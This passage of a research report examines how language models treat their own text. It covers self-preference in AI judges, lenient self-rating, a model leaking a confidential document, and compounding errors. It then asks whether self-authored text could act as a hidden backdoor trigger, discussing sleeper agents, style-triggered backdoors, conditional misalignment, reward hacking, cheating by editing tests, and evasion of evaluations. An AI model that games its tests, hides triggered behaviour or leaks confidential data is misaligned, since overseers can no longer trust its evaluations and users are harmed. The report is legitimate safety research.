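A misaligned model would find it hard to exploit this reliably. As Wang and colleagues point out, to pass every time it would have to flag all inserted misconduct and never flag its own. Mistaking even a few inserted transcripts for its own could expose it. Developers also use prefills in ordinary products, so a model that notices one can't be sure it is being tested.

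Evaluators can make inserted text harder to notice by having the tested model imitate its ordinary answers, or by sampling from it many times and using a real output that fits. They can also check the raw requests for stray formatting. The results with imitated answers suggest that such measures help a lot, though the researchers tested imitated answers only on preference questions.

Another approach is to insert ordinary conversations instead of invented ones, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models then suspect they are being tested about as often as they do in real use. A model could still notice that the earlier replies aren't its own without concluding that it is being tested.

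Wang and colleagues want developers to track prefill awareness in their most capable models and to report detection and resistance separately. They cite the 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among evaluations that use inserted text. Newer Claude models no longer accept a half-written answer at the end of the input, so outsiders can't repeat all of the paper's tests on them. Outsiders can still insert a false earlier reply, which was the type of insertion Opus 4.5 detected least often.

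## How do judgement and accuracy change when a model works from its own text?

When models grade answers, approve code or carry out tasks with hundreds of steps, they may be working from text they wrote themselves. Researchers have found that models can judge such text too kindly, repeat its mistakes and overlook errors they would correct in someone else's. A model might do this because it recognises the text as its own, but it could also be reacting to how predictable the text is, to the role marker or simply to the content. In those cases, the same text by another author would have the same effect.

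### Do judges prefer their own answers or predictable ones?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' verdicts with people's. They used conversations and human votes from the Arena leaderboard. Their measure of self-preference is

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people prefer that one)

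GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one, a difference of 52 percentage points. However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. In the remaining 12%, the two answers may have been close in quality, and a judge that had written neither might have disagreed with people just as often.

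Wataoka and colleagues suspected that models acting as judges favour text they find predictable (low perplexity), as their own text usually is. For six open models, they grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and counted how often the judge chose each answer, without telling it which answers it had written. Five of the six favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people. Those four showed much the same preference whether or not one of the answers was their own.

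On this account, a judge prefers familiar text, including its own, and doesn't need to recognise which text it wrote. But the researchers couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, so they didn't test the explanation on the model with the largest bias.

Predictability also explains only part of what judges prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of how judges treat answers in different languages, reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, a judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

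### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A model that writes good answers should often choose them when it acts as a judge. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers to separate this legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind, where a judge picks its own answer even though the other one is better. The harmful kind persisted, particularly on questions the judge had answered incorrectly.

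Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noticed a problem with this. If a judge got a question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, so it may also pick the wrong answer when somebody else wrote it. They therefore looked for another model's wrong answer to the same question and had the judge compare it with the same better answer. The excess self-preference is

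excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

For subjective tasks, such as summaries, other models decided which answer was worse. The table shows four of the results.

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
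| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers just as often. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. The excess was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it.

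In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. This weakens the earlier case that GPT-4 was unfairly biased towards its own summaries. However, there were only 104 such cases, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. The control also doesn't address the finding that fine-tuning raised recognition and self-preference together.

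The excess in the larger models could have causes other than recognition. A judge that gave a wrong answer would probably repeat the error when judging that answer, but it may be able to detect a different error by another model. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only other models that had given the same wrong answer, and the results were consistent, though less precise. Shared errors therefore can't easily explain all of the excess, but some of it could still arise because the judge's own wording is more predictable to it.

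### Changing two words

If judges rely on style, disguising the style should make them fairer. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using five judges and reading-comprehension questions. Each answer was a multiple-choice option with an explanation. They focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right, and had another model replace two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms.

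After the answers were edited, the judges recognised their own less often and were less likely to prefer them. In a check on 500 examples, people rated the original and edited versions as equal in quality. The edits changed a judge's preferences much more when it had written one of the answers than when it was comparing two other models' answers.

So the judges were sensitive to something specific to their own text, though not necessarily to its authorship. A model tends to produce words to which it assigns high probability, so replacing one with a synonym makes the text less predictable to that model in particular. Some detectors of machine text rely on the same effect. To tell whether the judges responded to authorship or predictability, researchers could use only synonyms to which the judge assigns the same probability as the original words.

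Mahbub and Feng next had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer into the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose, and so did the judges' apparent ability to recognise their own answers. With both answers in the same style, the judges seem to have picked whichever answer they agreed with. This complicates another of the paper's results, a correlation of 0.63 between recognising a wrong answer and preferring it. A judge that picks the answer it agrees with, both when asked which answer is its own and when asked which is better, would produce such a correlation without recognising its writing.

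To test whether judges preferred their own style or the answer they believed, the researchers had the judge write an explanation for the competitor's option and the competitor write one for the judge's. When the competitor's option, which was correct, came with the judge's own explanation, the three larger judges became more likely to choose it and the two smaller ones less likely. Larger models may simply write more convincing explanations, but the wording could evidently outweigh their original choice of answer.

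### The same action in a different turn

A judge usually sees both answers in a user's message, but coding agents often review work that is already in their own side of the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this placement affects the verdict in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had ten models rate code patches and other actions, either in a new conversation where the user presented the action or after the same action had appeared in the assistant's turn.

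GPT-5's ratings of its own patches show the effect most clearly, because software tests had established which patches worked. When the user presented the patches, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, so a working patch almost always got a higher rating than a broken one. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated a patch in the same reply, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch one turn later. The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

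Some consequences were serious. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads). In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 when it read about the leak in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had leaked the document itself.

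Telling a model that it was the author had little effect. When the user presented an insecure patch, average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 between prompts that named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. GPT-4 had reacted much more strongly to false authorship labels on XSUM summaries, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

The role marker wasn't enough by itself either. When Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's work presented in the assistant's turn, ratings shifted less than when models rated their own work. With essays prepared in advance, only three of the ten models rated the text as less harmful when it appeared to be theirs, and Gemma 3 27B rated it 2.4 points more harmful. In scenarios involving scam emails and fake virus warnings, however, ratings shifted in the models' favour even though researchers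 had prepared the actions.

In the coding tests, the bias was largest when the model's own text appeared in the assistant's turn. Familiarity can't explain this, because the same model read the same patch in both conditions. The model might recognise its style and use the role marker as confirmation. Or it might check whether the patch matches what it had been about to write, as Claude models seem to do with inserted words.

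Asvin G. and Lindsey found that entropy is lowest on a model's own text in the assistant's turn, which suggests a simpler explanation. If the confidence reflected in that low entropy carried over into the rating, the model would be lenient without identifying who wrote the patch. Nobody has tested this. Whatever the cause, developers can avoid most of the problem by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating.

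### How errors lead to more errors

Small errors matter a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the formula behind these figures, which mainly assumes that accuracy per step stays constant. They then showed that accuracy falls as a task goes on.

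The task was to keep a running total. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of a set of common words a number, and in each turn the user gave the model a word whose number it had to add to the total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of an initial group, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models struggled because the conversation was getting long or because it contained their earlier mistakes. They wrote artificial histories with controlled shares of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

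Despite the name, the model wasn't reading its own text. The researchers had made up the answers, so the histories were foreign text by this report's definition, and they still lowered accuracy. The experiment also doesn't show that the role marker matters, because no version put the same errors in the user's messages. The simplest explanation is that models continue patterns, so a history of wrong sums works like a set of examples of how to get sums wrong.

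Other work describes similar imitation in agents. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models attend strongly to matching positions in their previous replies and copy those replies as though they were worked examples. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat an action they have just seen fail, even when the feedback is perfect. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, although such descriptions can't establish the cause.

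Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer to those earlier answers. Deleting older turns also helped a model that didn't reason, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on the deleted turns.

### What happens when the history is the model's own

A newer experiment used replies that the models had written themselves. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks in pieces over several messages. They then replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

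The average change was small, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions, but fell by 0.133 on writing code, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its replies, while the other four models did better. Shorter conversations don't explain the results. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply gave a gain of 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version.

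*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also reports that models often do almost as well when their past replies are removed. One-sentence summaries of those replies, or just the latest exchange, often worked as well as the full history. When the full replies were kept, errors and habits of style could spread from one turn to the next. But neither study replaced the replies with another model's of similar quality, so the harm could come from what the replies contained rather than who wrote them.

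An agent's history can contain useful experience as well as errors. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Some types of error may be easier to recover from, so the difference doesn't prove that the agents learned from their first recovery.

Removing errors from an agent's history can also backfire. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value into a system, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers measured the share of the next few entries that the new model got right.

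| Change to the history | Entries right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The agent's action rewritten as if it had entered the correct value | 44% |
| A note from the user with no useful information | 51% |
| A note from the user that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 66% |

The wrong value stayed in the system in every case. If the visible error had been the main problem, rewriting the history should have helped. The new model may instead have concluded that the step was finished and moved on. Recognition of style is an unlikely explanation here too, because different models had written the histories. The new model seems to have been influenced more by what the history implied about the remaining work than by who had made the mistake.

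### Correcting other people's mistakes

Models can also miss an error in their own turn that they would correct in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors in both places. In the simplest example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 came either at the end of the user's message or as the beginning of the model's answer. The blind spot compares how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

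blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in the model's turn / success after an error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

This can't depend on the models correctly recognising their own writing, because they hadn't written the errors. The role marker is a better explanation, but the model's task also differed. An error in the model's turn is part of an unfinished answer, which the model may end there, whereas after a user's message it has to start a new reply. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to the conversational role and makes no claim about authorship.

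In two small models, Tsui calculated the average difference between the activations when an error was in a user message and when it was in the model's own turn. Shifting the activations towards the user-message state made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. But adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average while barely moving the activations in that direction, so a model can start correcting itself without first treating the text as somebody else's.

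The training data probably explains the missing habit of self-correction. In several common fine-tuning datasets, at least half the examples contain none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples, which contain many such words, reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none.

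When Tsui put errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answers to the rest, so the 64.5% figure is not the share of real mistakes that models could fix but don't. Inserting errors helps separate a model's ability to correct mistakes from its habit of doing so, but it exaggerates how much a model would gain by treating its own work as someone else's.

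Reasoning seems to help models both when they continue from text that contains errors and when they try to correct errors. But when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason, more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the lenient ratings they had found. The leniency may therefore have a different cause from the inaccuracy.

### Does a model's own text help it plan?

A model's own text might also have benefits. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that models plan poorly at first because human prompts differ from the language that models themselves produce. They describe the choice of a response with Bayes' rule:

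P(response | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | response) × P(response)

The last term represents the responses the model tends to give in this kind of task. Many responses fit a human-written prompt, so the model's habits have a large influence. As the model's own words accumulate, fewer continuations fit, and the plan should stabilise. This account requires only that the model's own text leaves less uncertainty, not that the model recognises it.

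In the first experiment, two small chat models each produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random people. The researchers used each model's activations to predict the guess it would make three steps later. Near the end of the sequences, the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation in those guesses for Llama-3.1-8B and close to 100% for Qwen-2.5-7B, much more than at the start.

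That could mean the models had firmer plans, or the sequences may have settled into repetitive patterns that made later numbers easy to predict, because the software always chose the most probable token. The increase could also come from having more text of any kind, since the researchers didn't compare the result with an equally long list of human guesses.

Their second experiment has a better comparison. The models saw 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the list. The researchers then started again with only each model's own 64 numbers as examples. The table shows Llama's average first number in each case.

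| True average | After real random numbers | After Llama's own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that a model's own text reduces the initial bias. For Llama, the first number was closer to the true average in five of the seven cases and further away in the other two. For Qwen, none of the differences was statistically significant. The model's own list might also have a different average or spread from the real random numbers, which would change what a good answer is. A fairer test would use two lists with the same average and spread that differ only in where the numbers came from.

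### Which effects need recognition?

Few of these experiments changed only the author of a text. The table groups the effects by the simplest explanation that fits each one.

| Explanation | Effects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text or patterns | Preference for predictable answers; errors that lead to more errors; perhaps firmer plans | Foreign text has much the same effect on preference and errors; the account of planning needs only lower uncertainty |
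| Role marker | Missed errors in the assistant's turn; lenient ratings of prepared computer actions | The models hadn't written the text |
| Possibly recognition of style | Lenient ratings of a model's own code; sensitivity to two changed words; excess preference for its own wrong answers | The effects are stronger when the model wrote the text |

The sorting is rough because an effect can have more than one cause. A model's answers about authorship can't show which causes are at work, since Wang and colleagues found that these answers had little relation to the model's resistance to inserted text.

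The lenient code ratings are the hardest to explain without some form of recognition. Researchers could test this by having another model rewrite a model's patch and leaving the new version in the assistant's turn. The rewritten patch would need to work the same way and be equally predictable to the model that rates it. If the leniency disappeared, the original style must have contributed to it. If it remained, the model would more likely be responding to the role marker and to what the code does.

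## Could a model's own text act as a hidden trigger?

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a model's behaviour. An attacker can plant one by training the model to behave normally until a secret phrase appears. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour and its trigger a backdoor. Ordinary training can also create triggers that nobody intended. If a model's own text were one of these, the model could pass its safety tests and then behave differently a few hours into a job, once its own words filled the transcript.

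A model's own text could act as a hidden trigger if the model has an internal signal that marks text as its own, training has tied some behaviour to that signal, and the developer's tests don't activate it. Post-trained models probably have such a signal, or something close to it, and some common tests don't activate it. The second condition has the weakest support, because the evidence that training ties a behaviour to the signal is only indirect.

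### A trigger that isn't a phrase

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that follows a target policy if the input contains the trigger and a baseline policy otherwise. In the paper's experiments, the trigger is a short string. A model's own text can't be a trigger of this kind, because a model can write almost any string. The trigger would have to be a property of the whole input, such as the strength of the evidence that the model wrote it. The model would then switch to the target policy once the log-likelihood ratio from the theory section passed a threshold favouring the model as the author. The model can't calculate that ratio exactly, so it would need a stand-in, such as how predictable the text is or how well it matches the model's style.

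A trigger like this would be hard to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that gets a model to repeat memorised training examples, then searches them for strings of up to ten tokens that change the model's attention patterns, lower its entropy and alter its output. It recovered working triggers from a broad range of deliberately backdoored models. But authorship isn't a string that a model could leak. Post-trained models also have lower entropy on their own text even without a backdoor, so a drop in entropy there wouldn't point to one.

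It also matters whether the signal marks the model's own text or machine text in general. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes a general cue, the absence of words that common sampling settings rule out. This absence may make different models' text more alike, so a trigger that depended on it could also be set off by another chatbot's text. Tests would then catch the trigger if they used machine-written transcripts, but not if they used only human-written ones.

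### Planted triggers based on style

Attackers can use machine-written style as a trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, trained classifiers, such as ones that sort reviews into positive and negative, to give a chosen answer whenever a language model had reworded the text. When ChatGPT did the rewording, the attack worked 97.35% of the time on average across five datasets. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by about two percentage points. A few of the successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since rewording can blur whether a review is positive.

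Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, extended style triggers to models that generate text, testing seven from families including Llama and GPT. With a biblical style as the trigger, the planted behaviour appeared in at least 97% of the cases where it was supposed to and at most 2.5% of the others, even on tasks the attacker hadn't prepared for. Another of their six styles was orderly, step-by-step exposition, which is close to how chat assistants already write.

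Safety training may not remove a backdoor. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models they called sleeper agents, and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning failed to remove them. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to behave that way, made the backdoors harder to detect.

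Those triggers were fixed strings. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, used a cue that the model had to infer, as it would have to infer authorship. Their models misbehaved when given news headlines from after their training cutoff. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more easily than backdoors triggered by a simple phrase, although the difference was smaller in the larger model.

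Text length may also affect how well a style trigger survives. After planting their triggers, Li and colleagues trained the classifiers further on clean data. The table shows how often text reworded by ChatGPT still produced the attacker's answer.

| Collection | Average length in tokens | Success at first | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 19 | 90% | 56% |
| News items | 38 | 98% | 85% |
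| Amazon reviews | 79 | 99% | 93% |
| Yelp reviews | 136 | 99% | 97% |

The trigger survived best in the longest texts, which is consistent with each token adding a little evidence of machine authorship. But the collections also differ in subject and size, so length may not be the only cause.

None of these studies used the reading model's own text as the trigger. Such a trigger would probably be easy to plant, since models quickly learn to pick out their own text when trained to. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that triggers planted to make a model switch languages mostly use the attention components that ordinarily encode the output language. A model that already registers its own text might therefore need little extra training to act on it.

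### Triggers that nobody planted

Unintended triggers are common. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched current models for normal behaviour that appeared in the wrong place. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Something about the form of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

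The researchers traced several such failures to their source in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, whose training data is public. The data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and answers that rejected the premise. They made up less than 0.03% of the 940,000 examples in its supervised training. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained without these questions, or with similar questions with true premises added, made the mistake less often, so the false-premise questions were a cause.

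Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove these habits. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets contained many questions in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and many answers that called algebra software, which Tülu 3 can't access. Adding LaTeX to ordinary questions made the model pretend to use the software 50% more often, which lowered its accuracy. The habit persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics.

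Unintended triggers can also cause much worse behaviour. Training a model on something narrow and bad, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested some common remedies in *Conditional misalignment* and found that the misalignment often remained but appeared only when a trigger was present.

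In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the system message asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

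The researchers supplied the bad data but didn't choose the triggers, and some were hard to predict. One model learned to take on Hitler's persona when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the persona.

In all these cases the cue was a topic, a format or a form of words. Dubiński and colleagues cite a case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to a model's own text acting as the cue. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward during reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts removed the misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agent tasks. An agent's transcript usually contains far more of the model's own text than a short chat does, but it also has different tasks, tools and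 formatting, any of which would be an easier cue to learn.

### How training could tie behaviour to authorship

Post-training mostly adjusts what the model writes in the assistant's turn. During reinforcement learning, that turn contains text the model has just written, but it doesn't when the model is trained on someone else's example answers.

Suppose example answers teach a model to be honest in conversation, and reinforcement learning accidentally rewards it for faking test results on coding tasks. The model could learn either of two rules that fit everything it has seen but lead to opposite behavior in new situations.

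| Rule | In a long chat | In a coding task after a human-written history |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat on coding tasks | Honest | Cheats |
| Cheat after reading its own text | Cheats | Honest |

The model would more likely learn the rule about coding, because the subject of a conversation is easier to detect than its authorship. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach honesty and harmlessness, so the model's own text comes before good behaviour as well as bad, which weakens its correlation with bad behaviour. The model would learn the rule about authorship only if the behaviour followed its own text across many subjects and no simpler cue predicted it.

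Some evidence suggests that training a model on its own text creates weaker triggers than training it on another model's text. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system message that told it to do so. When they repeated that message after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them. The reduction was also large in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. These experiments used supervised training on a model's samples and tested a trigger in the system message, so they don't rule out that authorship itself could act as a trigger after reinforcement learning.

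Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open whether reinforcement learning could produce a qualitatively different kind of recognition from the one they measured. They tracked how this training changed a model's entropy on its own text, but not whether other behaviour changed too.

A link might also arise through reasoning rather than a coincidence in the data. janus argues that a model with no incentive to consider the effects of its predictions shouldn't seek power as a means to other goals, although it can still imitate people who do. If a model worked out that it was generating the text, it would have reason to treat its words as actions with consequences. janus presents this as a theoretical concern, and no experiment has yet connected it with a change in how a model behaves on its own text.

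### Which tests would leave the cue out

A multiple-choice test contains almost none of the model's own text. A test that inserts a half-finished history contains none until the model takes over. An ordinary question with a written answer contains a few hundred tokens of it by the end, and a long agent test, in which the model writes every turn itself, contains as much as real use does. Some tests therefore contain much less of the model's own text than real use does, but developers can close this gap by running longer tests.

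Tests with short answers could still miss a trigger that depends on accumulated evidence. In the two-token example from the section on theory, the model writes A somewhat more often than people do. Suppose the model misbehaves once the evidence that it wrote the text reaches odds of 10,000 to 1, or about 9.2 nats. The table shows how likely the model is to be past that threshold after reading its own text.

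| Tokens of own text | Chance of being past the threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% |
| 300 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A developer who ran 1,000 tests with 100-token answers would probably see nothing wrong, while nearly every long run would set off the behaviour.

Real triggers may not be this precise. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete versions of a planted trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less likely to respond to partial triggers. If a trigger based on the model's own text were similarly imprecise, short tests would produce occasional failures, and a developer who ran many of them might notice.

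The example also assumes that the model keeps a running total of the evidence. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama's activations encode running averages of its recent entropy and surprise, but unlike a total, these averages give older tokens less and less weight. Llama's extra surprise at text in another character's voice also shrank as the text went on. A trigger that relied on recent surprise might therefore get worse at distinguishing the model's own text from other text as the text got longer.

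### The case against

A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no demonstrated case of a model's own text acting as a trigger that nobody had planted. The closest is probably Khullar and colleagues' finding that models were lenient when they rated their own code in the assistant's turn. But in that study, GPT-5's judgement got worse and did not switch to a different pattern.

The other measured effects are gradual too. Asvin G. and Lindsey report shifts in entropy, but no point at which a model suddenly started to behave differently. This is only weak evidence against a switch, because they measured confidence on simple questions, which might not reveal a harmful behaviour. Training could also make a model's behaviour change sharply when a gradual signal passes a threshold.

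Base models show no measured gap in entropy between their own text and text from other sources, so any trigger of this kind would probably have to come from post-training. That makes the hypothesis easier to test, since researchers can compare versions of a model from before and after each post-training stage.

Models also rarely comment on who wrote a text unless asked, as Wang and colleagues found. Even when something is obviously wrong with the text, a model may misjudge who caused it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which software secretly replaces every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, and the model then continues from the altered text. Qwen2.5-14B treated "doormat" as a mistake in the user's question, and Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "rowboat" as its own mistake.

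This is evidence against deliberate scheming that depends on the model identifying whose text it is reading. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit, because a trigger can change a model's behavior even if the model can't report it. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, presumably couldn't have explained why it disputed a correct sum.

### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, use a model's own output to look for backdoors. They start with an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, and send the model's reply back to it as the next user message. They repeat this for up to ten steps. They hoped the text would drift towards whatever the model had trained on, including any triggers.

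The researchers planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and tried 20 opening messages on each. Self-feeding exposed the backdoor in five of the six models and in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and message. Sending the same message ten times exposed it in only one combination, where the message came from a user who had lost some credentials and was already close to a trigger.

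Self-feeding also raised two false alarms, both on a clean version of Llama 3.2. In one, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras while discussing image recognition. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models.

The triggers in all of these models were requests, for example for passwords or customer data, rather than authorship. But the models ended up writing such requests themselves. One chain on a Mistral model began with a question about Python. The replies shrank to short offers of help, and at step 8 the model wrote a request for database credentials. That request set off the backdoor when it came back as a user message.

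Hasan and Hossain attribute this to the training data, in which 80% of the examples contained a backdoor. A model that receives its own reply as a user message tends to write another user message, and most of the user messages it was trained on were triggers. They note that realistic attacks poison only about 1% to 3% of the data, and they haven't tested the method at that rate.

The method also presents each output alone in the user's turn, with no conversation history, so the model's own text never builds up in the assistant's turn as it would in a long job. Still, the results suggest another way a model's own text could cause trouble. A model that works for hours might eventually write a phrase or format that happens to be a trigger, and then react to it. The trigger would have the same effect if someone else wrote it, so evaluators could look for it without reproducing the model's style.

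### An experiment that could settle the question

Asvin G. and Lindsey varied both the author of a text and the role marker, but they didn't vary the length and measured only entropy. A more decisive experiment would vary author, role marker and length, and measure the model's behavior.

Researchers could take real runs in which a model fixes software and has the chance to cheat, for example by editing the tests instead of the program, and stop each run just before that choice. Another model would then rewrite the tested model's messages, keeping every fact, action and tool result the same. The original and rewritten versions would each appear either in the assistant's turns or as a log in a user message, with either a few hundred or many thousands of tokens of history. The researchers would compare how often the model cheats in each of these eight conditions.

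| What changes the rate of cheating | Likely explanation | Consequence for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Own text isn't a trigger for this behaviour | Rewritten histories are a fair test |
| The role marker only | The model follows the marker, whoever wrote the text | Inserted assistant turns work, but logs in a user message don't |
| The author, in either turn | The model responds to wording or style | The history must use the model's own wording |
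| The author, only in the assistant's turn | Style and role marker act together | The model must have written its earlier turns |
| The author, only in long histories | Evidence builds up with length | Short tests could miss the behaviour |
| The length only | Long histories change behaviour, whoever wrote them | Long histories by any author would reveal the problem |

If authorship appeared to have an effect, researchers would need a further check, because the rewritten text might be clumsier or less predictable. They could use two different models for the rewriting and keep only versions that are as predictable to the tested model as the original. If the effect remained, general familiarity with the text would be a less likely cause. To distinguish a switch from a gradual effect, they could add histories of intermediate length and sample many continuations of each history. If the effect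 were a switch, a given history would nearly always produce either the low rate of cheating or the high one.

The experiment would have to be large if cheating is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 770 independent histories in each condition, or more than 6,000 in all. Before relying on a negative result, they should also plant a trigger in a copy of the model, one activated by the model's own text, and check that the experiment detects it.
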